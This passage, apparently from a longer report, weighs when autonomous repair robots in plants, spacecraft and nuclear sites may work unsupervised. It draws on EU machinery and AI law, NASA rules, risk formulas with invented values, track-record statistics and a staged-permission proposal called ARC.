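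A robot could therefore replace a valve at night while its supervisor was busy with something else, but only if the supervisory function stayed on. Keeping it on is easier in a plant with a dependable network than in a tunnel, where the connection may fail halfway through a job. The regulation also requires that losing the connection not create a hazard. A robot that froze with a coolant line open would not comply, so its designers have to give it a safe way to stop.

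The supervisor may only order the machine to start, stop or move to a safe position and state. Correcting the angle of a wrench would therefore require a separate remote-control mode. Anyone using that mode to steer the robot itself around the plant would become what the regulation calls a "driver". A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control or if no validation signal arrives within a set time.

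The supervisor rule does not cover a robot arm bolted to the floor, because the arm is not mobile. Some general rules still apply. For example, if a fault in unsupervised machinery could endanger people, the machinery must give a warning by sound or light.

### Safety functions that learn

The regulation requires an independent body to assess any safety function that uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", so the manufacturer cannot certify it alone. A safety function serves to remove or reduce a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. Software that learns to recognise a person in the robot's path would qualify, but software that has learned to tighten a bolt might not, even though a badly tightened bolt could injure someone later.

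It is also unclear which learned software counts as self-evolving, because the regulation does not define the term. The term clearly covers software that keeps learning at the plant, but manufacturers could argue that it does not cover a model whose training ended before the robot was sold.

For control systems with self-evolving behaviour that work at varying levels of autonomy, the regulation adds three requirements:

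- They must not make the machine act beyond "its defined task and movement space".
- They must allow people to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.
- They must be able to record data on safety-related decisions by software that performs safety functions, and keep it for one year.

The first requirement would cover a robot that closed the correct valve and then also closed the one next to it. The manufacturer also has to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if the change could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A plant that taught its robot to recover from failures, as Liu and colleagues did with motherboards, would have to make sure that training did not affect anything that protects people.

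This law does not cover many of the repairs for which robots are most needed. It excludes machinery installed on seagoing vessels and mobile offshore units, and machinery for nuclear installations if complying with the law could undermine nuclear safety.

### When the AI Act applies

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. A repair system could count as high-risk in two ways. It could be a safety component of a product that needs independent assessment under EU product law, as a learned safety function in a robot does. Or it could be a safety component in the management and operation of certain critical infrastructure, including the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

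The infrastructure group probably includes software that decides which section of a leaking gas main to shut off, but probably not a robot that changes a worn gas meter. Lawyers could argue either way about many systems in between, such as a planner that both isolates a pump and replaces it.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed these duties. Those for AI in critical infrastructure had been due to start in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products in August 2027. The amending law entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). With the Machinery Regulation included, the dates are now:

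| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone AI systems, including those in critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under other EU safety laws, with separate arrangements for machinery |

The amendments changed the date for machinery and also limited which articles of the Act apply directly to AI that is high-risk because it is part of a machine. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a few still do, and that Article 14, on human oversight, is not one of them. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the EU will instead write the high-risk requirements for machines into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Until it does, a manufacturer cannot know exactly what oversight its robot will have to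 allow.

As the amended Act is worded, AI that is high-risk because of its role in infrastructure does not get this exemption. The same robot could therefore be fully subject to Article 14 from December 2027 if it helped protect an electricity network, but not if it did similar work in a chemical plant.

### What Article 14 demands

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system in a safe state. Oversight must increase with the system's risk and autonomy.

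The article does not require a person to approve each step, so an operator could comply with a human on the loop. Under the article, supervisors should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness may not prevent this bias, given the evidence on how people monitor reliable machines. The Machinery Regulation addresses the problem through design, by directing manufacturers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration".

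The company using the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the duty to ensure competence still applies after the amendments. Authority may be the hardest of these to provide, because a supervisor who gets into trouble for every needless stop is not really free to stop the system.

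The two EU laws differ on how much control a person should have. Under Article 14, a person should be able to reverse what the AI has done, whereas the supervisory function for mobile machinery allows a person only to start the machine, stop it or move it to safety. A separate remote-control mode might satisfy both laws. But some actions, such as stripping a thread, cannot be reversed, and oversight of those would be of little use unless a person could refuse them beforehand.

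### NASA's rules for crewed spacecraft

On a crewed system, the people at risk from a bad repair may also be the only ones close enough to intervene. NASA's *Technical Requirements for Human-Rating* (2023) requires that the crew be able to manually override high-level software and automation, unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. NASA's definition of a catastrophe covers a death, a permanent disability, or the loss of a major part of the spacecraft that could lead to either.

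This gives the crew a right to take over, but it does not require the software to get approval first. A robot could start replacing a pump while everyone slept and still comply, as long as the crew could intervene. The exception could remove the right to override just when the crew were most worried. For example, if the robot had disconnected a coolant line and was holding it shut, a sudden change to manual control might be the most dangerous option. This is another reason to plan safe stopping points into the repair.

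NASA also requires that functions needed to keep the crew alive can work without help from Earth. Under NASA's software handbook, these functions must not depend on the crew either, because the crew may be absent or incapacitated. People must still be able to overrule the software when they are able to help. If survival depends on a repair, the requirement to work without help gives the operator a reason to let a robot start it alone.

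The standard requires the spacecraft to have a way to limit the harm from hazardous software behaviour, because it is very difficult to prove that complex software has no such behaviour. An operator who relied on a robot's good test results without such a backup would go against the purpose of this rule.

When an uncrewed spacecraft, such as a free-flying repair robot, manoeuvres close to a crewed one, the crew must also be able to tell it to hold, continue or move away. The crew does not need a full set of controls for the robot.

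### What nuclear regulators have said

Nuclear regulators have so far offered mostly principles for AI rather than rules. In September 2024, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper recommends that developers consider how much autonomy an AI has and what would happen if it failed. It is not binding, and each regulator still applies its own country's law.

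The US commission had already set out a scale in its AI strategic plan for 2023 to 2027. At the first two levels, AI assists or augments human decisions. At the third, the machine decides under human supervision, and at the fourth it decides without human intervention. The commission expects that higher levels may need greater scrutiny, but the scale does not prohibit the fourth. Like the older scales of automation, it cannot describe a whole repair with one number.

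British nuclear law mostly sets goals and leaves the site's operator to show how it will meet them. The operator would have to make a safety case for an unsupervised robot and show that the risk was as low as reasonably practicable. This is hard to do while the assurance of autonomous systems "remains unresolved", as Farrell and colleagues put it. They describe a more manageable approach from underground mines, where engineers developing an inspection drone focused on making sure it could retrace its path and land safely after a failure such as a lost signal. A nuclear operator could likewise prove that its robot always stops safely before trying to prove that it always repairs correctly.

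### Rules written for people who can be hurt

Before a technician opens a machine, someone has to cut off its electricity, pressure and any other energy that could injure the technician. The US workplace rule on this, known as lockout/tagout, relies heavily on personal responsibility. Workers who service a machine put their own locks on the switches or valves that isolate it, and check that the energy is off. Normally only the worker who fitted a lock may remove it, so workers can prevent a restart that would injure them.

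A robot can turn a valve and even fit a lock, but it can't take over that role. The US rule covers maintenance in which unexpected energy could harm employees, so it may not apply when a robot works in an empty room. But isolating the equipment also protects people nearby, since a valve that reopens during a robot's repair could still release ammonia into the next room.

EU machinery law has a similar gap. It requires isolators to be lockable where an "operator" cannot check from every accessible point that the energy is still off. The text on EUR-Lex defines an operator as a person, including one who repairs the machine, so a robot doing the same repair is not an operator. The remote supervisor may count as one, but a lock on a valve 200 kilometres away does little to protect the supervisor, who cannot check it by hand.

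If the robot jams and people have to go in, the original duty to isolate the plant applies again. They also have to isolate the robot, which may have a charged battery, a raised arm and a part in its gripper. Cutting its power could make it drop the part. The Machinery Regulation allows some circuits to stay live to hold parts, if the manufacturer takes special steps to keep people safe.

An operator could preserve the lock's purpose by using a sensor outside the robot's control to confirm that the energy is off. Software would then keep the isolation in place until a named person released it. Anyone entering the area would still fit their own lock. No rule written for human repairers specifies this arrangement, so for now operators have to design it themselves.

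### Does a named approver keep someone accountable?

Many people would answer all these uncertainties by requiring a named person to approve the repair. That person would have to explain the decision if it went wrong, and would have a reason to refuse if the repair looked unsafe. Without a named person, the manufacturer can blame the operator, the operator can blame the software, and the software's developer can blame the way the operator used it. Aviation already works partly like this. In the EU, an authorised engineer signs a release before an aircraft returns to service after maintenance, often for work that other people did.

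In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person in an automated system can take the blame for a failure even though they had little control over what happened. This protects the system and the companies behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because of a control room light that showed only that the valve had received the command to close. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators. A supervisor who approves a robot's repair because the robot's software reports success is in much the same position.

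Elish's argument rests on a few detailed cases, so it shows how the wrong person can be blamed but not how often this happens. Some supervisors who are blamed do have control. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Accident investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency. She had a brake pedal and a clear duty to watch, but Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly.

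The aviation example has limits too. The engineer who signs can inspect the aircraft, order the work redone and refuse to release it. A signature is a much weaker safeguard if the person signing sees only a green light on a screen.

### One failed repair

An invented case shows where each view is right. In late 2028, a European chemical plant uses a mobile robot to replace a leaking ammonia valve. A remote supervisor is responsible for three robots that night. Her screen shows the correct bolt torque and a picture in which the joint looks normal, and after 40 seconds she approves the valve's return to service. But a seal inside the joint has folded. Two days later the seal fails, and the ammonia injures a passing technician.

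An investigation also finds that the operator had dropped the pressure test from routine valve jobs to save an hour, and that the manufacturer knew its gripper sometimes folded seals but had mentioned this only in the manual.

The supervisor is accountable in the sense that her name is on the form. But neither the torque reading nor the picture could have revealed the folded seal, and she had no button to order a pressure test. She could have refused approval and asked for a technician, but nothing on the screen gave her a reason to. Holding her mainly responsible would be a clear example of Elish's crumple zone.

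The operator had far more control. It chose the number of robots per supervisor, decided what the screen would show and removed the test that would probably have found the fault. The manufacturer had control over the gripper. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to design hazards out if they can, then protect people from those that remain, and finally warn users. A warning in the manual is a poor defence if a small change to the gripper would have solved the problem. The regulation also requires that reasonably foreseeable human errors not lead to hazardous situations, so the manufacturer could not easily blame a supervisor for trusting the display.

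The supervisor would probably not have to pay compensation. In many legal systems, employers pay for the negligence of their staff. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets injured people claim for a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless. In countries such as Canada, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for nuclear damage regardless of who caused it. The supervisor is therefore at greater risk of being blamed for failures they had little control over in disciplinary hearings, criminal cases and the press, where people look for an individual to hold responsible.

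It would be fair to blame the supervisor if she had only one robot to watch, the screen showed the pressure falling, and she approved the repair without looking. She would then have had the information, the time and the power to prevent the accident. The operator would still have to explain why its software allowed anyone to approve a joint that was losing pressure.

Naming an approver is worthwhile if the operator names people for the decisions they actually control. The supervisor can answer for what was on the screen. A manager should answer for dropping the pressure test and for giving one person three robots, and an engineer at the manufacturer should answer for the gripper. Someone would also be responsible for an unsupervised repair, namely whoever authorised the robot to work alone. That person may have had weeks to consider the decision, rather than the supervisor's 40 seconds.

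In practice, responsibility would depend largely on records, which the law does not guarantee. The Machinery Regulation's one-year record covers decisions by safety functions, which might not include the robot's judgement that the joint was sound. Manufacturers have to enable this record only so that authorities can check compliance, not so that a supervisor can defend herself. A latent fault may also take more than a year to appear. Before agreeing to approve a robot's repairs, a supervisor would be wise to ask for a copy of everything her screen shows for each repair, kept for as long as the part stays in service.

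## How an operator can decide task by task

Whoever authorises a robot to work alone is responsible for the repairs it makes, and needs a reason for trusting it with one job and not another. A general verdict on robots would not help much, because the same robot can be the safer choice for a valve on the seabed and the more dangerous one for an identical valve on a space station, where people live next to it.

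### Comparing the risks of one job

An operator can estimate the average number of deaths each choice would cause per job. The formulas and values below are invented for illustration. For most jobs, records of accidents, robot failures and supervisors' mistakes are too patchy to supply every value.

If a person does the repair, the expected number of deaths is

q + eL

If a robot works alone, it is

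s + rq′ + uL

The symbols have these meanings and, in this example, these values:

- q = 0.0001 is the worker's risk of dying during the repair.
- e = 0.001 is the chance that a person's repair leaves a latent fault.
- L = 0.1 is the average number of deaths that a latent fault causes.
- s = 0.00001 is the risk of a death while people deploy the robot.
- r = 0.2 is the chance that the job ends in a fallback entry.
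- q′ = 0.0002 is the risk of dying in that entry.
- u = 0.003 is the chance that the robot's repair leaves a latent fault.

A supervisor who catches 70% of the robot's latent faults would cut u to 0.0009. The three choices then compare as follows:

| Choice | Deaths among workers | Deaths from latent faults | Total per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| Robot alone | 0.00005 | 0.0003 | 0.00035 |
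| Robot with supervisor | 0.00005 | 0.00009 | 0.00014 |

Over 100,000 such jobs, that means 20 deaths if people do the repairs, 35 if robots work alone and 14 if robots work under supervision. The robot halves the danger to workers but triples the danger from bad repairs. A supervised robot is the best choice only if the supervisor catches more than half of the latent faults. That would be hard with only a camera, so the supervisor would probably have to rely mainly on a pressure test.

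The result depends heavily on L. If L were below 0.025, or one death for every 40 latent faults, the robot working alone would be safer than the person, even with the same poor record.

The formula makes the robot's score slightly too high, because it applies the robot's fault rate even to the one job in five that a person finishes. Correcting this would lower the score from 0.00035 to 0.00031 and leave the ranking unchanged.

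NASA has long compared risks in a similar way. In *Applications of the International Space Station Probabilistic Risk Assessment Model*, written around 2011, Grant and Lutomski describe how NASA decided where to keep the rail-mounted platform that carries the station's robotic arm. Crews used to leave the platform wherever it had last worked, to reduce wear on its machinery, but this exposed its cable to space debris. The analysis showed that the risk from debris was almost 100 times the risk from added wear, so NASA began returning the platform to a sheltered spot after each job. Large errors in the inputs would not change which of those risks is greater, but they might reverse the order of 0.0002 and 0.00014.

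### How long a clean record has to be

The robot working alone would match the person if its total fell to 0.0002. Its risk to workers is 0.00005, which leaves 0.00015 for latent faults. With L at 0.1, u has to fall from 0.003 to 0.0015.

A statistical rule, the rule of three, gives the number of jobs needed to show this. If nothing has gone wrong in n jobs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is because a robot that leaves latent faults at rate u has a (1 − u)ⁿ chance of completing n jobs in a row without one, which is about 5% when n times u equals 3. Setting 3/n equal to 0.0015 gives 2,000 jobs. A robot with that fault rate or higher would have at most about a 5% chance of completing all 2,000 without a latent fault.

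Drug companies use the same rule, and regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate. After 100 jobs without a failure, the upper limit on the robot's failure rate is 3%, but the actual rate could be lower.

The 2,000 jobs count as evidence only if someone properly checked them for latent faults. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a drug had no serious side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If an inspector finds only half of the latent faults, a clean record of 2,000 jobs supports a rate of 0.003, which is no better than the robot's starting point. The operator would then need 4,000 clean jobs. The inspection also has to be independent of the robot, because a faulty torque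 sensor could cause both a loose bolt and a reading that shows the bolt is tight.

One latent fault would raise the requirement from 2,000 jobs to about 3,160. The test is demanding even for a good robot. A robot with a true rate of 0.0003, one-fifth of the maximum allowed, would still have a 45% chance of at least one latent fault in 2,000 jobs.

Some robots could build up such a record quickly. In Turyshev's model of orbital data centres, robots swap about 74 computer cartridges a year for each megawatt, so a 100-megawatt centre would reach 2,000 swaps in little more than three months. But he allows for only 0.1 radiator panel failures or punctures per megawatt a year, so the same centre would take 200 years to reach 2,000 radiator repairs.

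For rare repairs, the operator needs evidence other than a count of past repairs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, recommends separate safety systems that do not depend on machine learning and that engineers can check by conventional methods. On a repair robot, this could be a mechanical clutch that slips before the wrench can strip a thread. Testing the clutch would justify some confidence in the robot before its first repair, although a clutch can't stop the robot from folding a seal.

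### When waiting changes the answer

A supervisor may not be available right away, and the broken part can hurt people during the wait. If the wait is expected to cause w extra deaths, the supervised robot's score is 0.00014 + w. When w is more than 0.00021, letting the robot start alone would be safer.

Suppose each hour of delay adds 0.00003 expected deaths. A robot that can start immediately should then work alone only if its supervisor would take more than seven hours to become available and a person sent in its place would take more than five hours to start. If delay were much more dangerous, at 0.001 expected deaths an hour, waiting for the supervisor would be safer only if they were available in less than 13 minutes.

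Slow work has the same effect as a late start. At 0.00003 deaths an hour, a supervised robot loses its advantage over a person if it takes more than two hours longer to do the job.

Closing the line, switching to a spare or moving people out of the area reduces w whether a person or a robot does the repair. An operator that cites urgency as a reason for unsupervised repair should therefore first have to explain why none of these is possible.

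### Six questions in order

Few operators will have a value for every symbol, and some jobs don't require them all. Turyshev allocates maintenance work by how repeatable it is, how uncertain the geometry is, how fast the response must be and how serious a failure would be. The questions below cover similar factors, ordered so that an early answer can be enough to decide.

1. Is the fault known? If not, the robot may look and measure, but a person should decide what to take apart. A long record of replacing valves is irrelevant if the valve is not the broken part.
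2. Can the action be undone? If not, a person should approve it beforehand. This applies to each step, since a robot can usually reopen a valve it has closed but cannot restore a pipe it has cut.
3. Is there a safe stop? *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a nuclear inspection robot with three modes: patrol, caution, in which it slows down, and emergency retrieval. These suit a robot that only takes measurements, but not one that has opened a coolant line. Without a safe stop, someone has to watch throughout, or engineers have to redesign the job.
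4. Can someone test the result independently? Turyshev recommends at least two physically different measurements of critical conditions such as coolant flow and latch position, because a sensor can fail in a way that looks the same as the fault it monitors. Without a good test, nobody can find out u, so the robot has no way to earn permission to work alone.
5. Who is harmed by failure? The answer determines L, and therefore how long a clean record the robot needs.
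6. How long can the repair wait? This comes last so that urgency does not crowd out the other questions. A deadline can justify using a robot that failed one of them only if the alternative is no repair in time.

### Three repairs

The questions lead to different choices for these three jobs:

| Question | Standard module swap | Leak of unknown origin in a crewed cabin | Valve in a high-radiation room |
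|---|---|---|---|
| Is the fault known? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can the action be undone? | Yes, unless a connector bends | Closing a hatch can; cutting away a panel cannot | Closing the line can; cutting out the valve cannot |
| Is there a safe stop? | Yes, with the module held and the power off | Only after the crew seals off the leak | Yes, after isolation |
| Is there an independent test? | Yes, a trial run | Yes, a separate pressure gauge | Yes, a pressure test |
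| Who is harmed by failure? | Customers lose computing | Everyone aboard | Nearby workers, perhaps the public |
| How long can it wait? | Weeks, with a reserve | Minutes or hours | Days, if the plant can do without the line |
| Choice | Unsupervised, after a clean record | People decide and robots help to search | Supervised autonomy |

In Turyshev's example of a module swap, a robot replaces a computer cartridge in an uncrewed data centre. Before opening any connection, the robot must discharge stored electricity, and independent sensors must confirm the discharge. The circuit holds 800 joules, enough to damage a connector or the robot's gripper. The new cartridge then does test work on a separate network and returns to full use gradually, so some hidden faults should appear before anyone relies on it.

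Nobody lives in the data centre, so L is close to zero. With the other values unchanged, the robot alone scores 0.00005 and a person scores 0.0001, even before counting the risk of the flight. The operator would still want the robot to have a clean record, but mainly to protect computing capacity. If the same kind of module controlled a space station's air supply, the answer to the fifth question would change, and the operator would need a much longer record before letting the robot work alone.

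In the leaking cabin, people are already exposed to the hazard, so using a robot doesn't spare them. The crew can create a safe stop by closing off one section at a time, which also helps locate the leak, because only the leaking section keeps losing pressure. Even closing a hatch is hard to automate. Grant and Lutomski explain that cables sometimes run through the space station's hatchways, and that someone has to remove them before closing the hatch in an emergency. Software that closed hatches by itself would need to detect every cable and confirm that nobody was on the wrong side.

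When a spacecraft cabin is leaking, the speed of the leak determines how much the software should be allowed to do. Suppose the cabin can lose another 20 kilopascals of pressure before the crew has to leave. If it loses 2 kilopascals an hour, the crew has ten hours, and engineers on the ground can help approve each step. If it loses 2 kilopascals a minute, the crew has only ten minutes, so the operator should have authorised a few reversible actions in advance, such as sealing an empty module. Fitting a patch should remain the crew's job unless nobody is aboard or able to act.

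Entering the high-radiation room to work on the valve is more dangerous. If q rises to 0.001 and q′ to 0.002, a person scores 0.0011, the robot alone 0.00071 and the supervised robot 0.0005. Fallback entries now account for 0.0004 of the robot's score, more than its latent faults do. Halving the chance of a fallback entry would save 0.0002, almost as much as adding the supervisor would. The operator might therefore benefit from spending money on ways to get a stuck robot out. Turyshev's design includes winches and tow points that work after a power failure, and similar equipment could help in a reactor building.

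A plant that replaces ten such valves a year would need 200 years to reach 2,000 jobs. It could rehearse 20 replacements a day on a mock-up and reach 2,000 in 100 days, but a clean new valve does not behave like one that has corroded in place for decades. For this job, a person should therefore keep supervising the robot and approve each irreversible step. The robot could still qualify to do some steps alone, such as surveying the room beforehand.

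### Granting permission in stages

A robot can build its track record in four stages: simulation, tests on physical equipment, supervised repairs and unsupervised repairs. Wang and colleagues propose a similar path for space robots, from simulation to the ground to space. Engineers would use data from each physical test to diagnose problems and then retest.

Each stage can reveal problems that the previous one missed. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot for grasping space debris that appeared to meet its requirements in simulation, but tests on a physical arm revealed the hardware's limits. Ground tests can also mislead if the arm is fixed to the floor, because an arm on a free-floating spacecraft pushes the spacecraft the other way as it moves, so the same turn of a joint takes the gripper to a different place.

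For supervised repairs, the operator should start with a person approving every step (human in the loop) and move to a person monitoring and intervening when needed (human on the loop) as the robot's record grows. The operator has to count every latent fault the supervisor catches as a failure by the robot. Otherwise, 2,000 clean jobs would show only that the robot and supervisor were good enough together, which wouldn't justify removing the supervisor.

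Jobs that a supervisor stopped early are harder to count, since nobody knows whether the robot would have done any damage. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses the same problem with software that makes a self-driving car brake. A car that stays safe after braking may not have needed to brake. Engineers can replay the event in simulation, but the answer depends on the quality of the simulation.

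Salako and Muhammad also show that logs recording success or failure, but not the type of failure, can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. A repair log should at least distinguish unfinished jobs, damage, latent faults and actions outside the task. It should also record the software version and the conditions, so that the operator can tell which jobs are comparable.

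An operator should start by authorising only a small batch of unsupervised repairs. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) suggests relaxing restrictions as monitored operation builds confidence. In its examples, confidence in a run of future jobs depends on the ratio of clean past jobs to future ones. After 2,000 clean repairs, an operator has much better grounds for authorising the next 200 than the next 20,000. The operator could inspect all 200 and, if they were sound, authorise a larger batch and inspect only a sample of it.

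### What should end the permission

A software update can change the robot's behaviour, so a record from the old version may no longer apply. Wang and colleagues want engineers, before releasing each updated model, to evaluate it separately and run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that nothing has got worse. If the update changes the learned policy that controls the wrench, the operator should return the robot to supervised work.

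Restarting the whole count after every update would be safer in one respect, but it could lead an operator to put off a security fix to keep its record of 2,000 jobs. Salako and Muhammad cite methods for giving a changed system some credit for its earlier record if there is good reason to think the change was an improvement. Keeping the wrench-control software separate from the rest also helps, because engineers can then fix the network connection without altering how the robot tightens a bolt.

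New conditions raise a similar problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much a self-driving car's safe driving in winter should count as evidence that it is safe in summer. In the paper's example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, yet 1,000 trouble-free winter trials replace only about 120 summer ones.

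The benefit of winter trials also levels off. With 200 clean summer trials, confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 rises from 84% with no winter trials to about 90% with 1,000, and more would add little. These figures come from a worked example with assumed inputs, so the ratio would be different for a valve robot. But the method offers an operator moving a robot to another plant a reasonable middle course between accepting its whole record and discarding it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

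A near miss should suspend the robot's permission even if nobody was hurt. If a force limiter stops the wrench just before it strips a thread, the robot has still made a mistake. Near misses are usually more common than accidents, so they give earlier warning. But staff may stop reporting them if every report takes a useful robot out of service, so sensor readings should trigger the suspension automatically where possible.

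### The ARC proposal

*ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026) turns similar ideas into a detailed scheme, Autonomous Robotics Compliance. The scheme is a proposal with no legal force. Eide and Holt published it in September as a preprint, before peer review, and their company, Wybe Labs, developed two of its three layers. Until 30 November 2026, the company is accepting comments on the part that grants permission.

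The first layer tests how the AI model responds to physical dangers. In the second, an independent body assesses the whole robot. The third grants permission for one robot to do one type of task at one site. A robot permitted to swap modules in one building would therefore need separate permission to replace valves there or to swap modules in another building.

Each permission has a level of autonomy:

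| Level | Name in ARC |
|---|---|
| A0 | Teleoperated |
| A1 | Assisted execution |
| A2 | Supervised task autonomy |
| A3 | Conditional autonomy |
| A4 | Limited high autonomy |
| A5 | Open autonomy |

Unsupervised repair would begin at A3, where robots may work for long periods without anyone observing them. No robot can qualify for A5 under ARC, because Eide and Holt think the evidence cannot yet support that level. A robot that keeps learning at its site can qualify for A3 at most, and one that learns from a whole fleet is generally limited to A2.

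Eide and Holt's main example is a robot that delivers meals in a care home. It starts at A2 with provisional permission. To earn A3, it needs at least 400 hours of supervised work at that site and no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention in 400 hours. It must also follow the prescribed response to problems at least 98% of the time and have no unresolved near miss or injury.

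If the robot later falls below the required standard, its permission is automatically suspended and drops one level. A near miss or minor injury also brings automatic suspension, and a serious injury ends the permission. Because these steps are automatic, managers who need the robot back at work can't influence the decision. But a drop from A4 to A3 might still leave a repair robot unobserved, so dropping straight to A2 would be safer for repairs. The operator would also need supervisors on call, or an automatic demotion could leave an urgent repair waiting for approval.

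ARC would need other changes for repairs. If a valve job takes two hours, 400 hours is only 200 jobs. Even if none of those jobs left a latent fault, the true fault rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%, ten times the rate in the worked example. ARC's conditions also don't specifically count latent faults. Eide and Holt acknowledge that the thresholds are not based on measurements.

ARC also bases some of its limits on how closely the robot touches people. Those limits would not apply to a robot fixing a valve in an empty room, even though a bad repair could kill someone later. After a problem, ARC requires the robot to secure whatever it is holding, announce its status, withdraw, notify the responsible person and wait. Withdrawing makes sense for a robot carrying a tray, but it could be disastrous if the robot is holding a coolant line shut.

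### What expected deaths leave out

The inputs are uncertain, and errors in some affect the result far more than errors in others. If the true value of u could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.006, the robot working alone could score anywhere from 0.00015, which is better than the person, to 0.00065, which is more than three times worse. The operator then can't choose from the calculation alone, but can use it to decide what to measure. Doubling u adds 0.0003 to the robot's score, while doubling s adds only 0.00001, so the operator should focus on inspecting finished repairs.

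A risk model may leave some things out. When Grant and Lutomski wrote, NASA's risk model for the station did not yet include software reliability, though analysts were working on it. It also left out heroic actions, because nobody could predict them reliably. Both omissions would favour the robot in a comparison with people, the second because people sometimes save a job by improvising. Grant and Lutomski advise against relying on such a model's results alone and say that experience and engineering judgement still matter.

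An average can also hide rare catastrophes. L is 0.1 whether one latent fault in ten kills one person or one in 1,000 kills 100. At a fault rate of 0.0015, the second case means 1.5 disasters per million jobs, and the operator would need about two million jobs without a disaster to support a rate that low. *CUBICS* (2026) makes the same point about self-driving cars, which would have to drive an impractical distance to show that catastrophes are rare enough. For such dangers, the operator needs a physical barrier that limits the damage, such as a compartment that people can seal.

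The rule of three also applies only if jobs are independent, and they are not if the robots share a software error. Weak joints caused by that error might all fail in the same cold week and leave the operator short of spares and people, even if robot repairs had no more faults on average than human repairs.

Adding up deaths also ignores who dies. When u is 0.0015, the robot alone and the person both score 0.0002, but using the robot halves the workers' risk and raises everyone else's by half. Workers usually have training, pay and some chance to refuse, while the neighbours of a chemical plant may have none of these and may not know that a robot has taken over the repairs.

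An operator could protect the public by requiring that robots leave no more latent faults than people do. In the example, u would have to fall to 0.001, and the operator would need 3,000 clean jobs instead of 2,000 to support that figure. But if the operator made no exceptions to this rule, workers could face great danger to spare the public a very small one. With u at 0.0015, using the robot in the high-radiation room would prevent about 12 worker deaths for each extra death from a latent fault, compared with only one in the original example.
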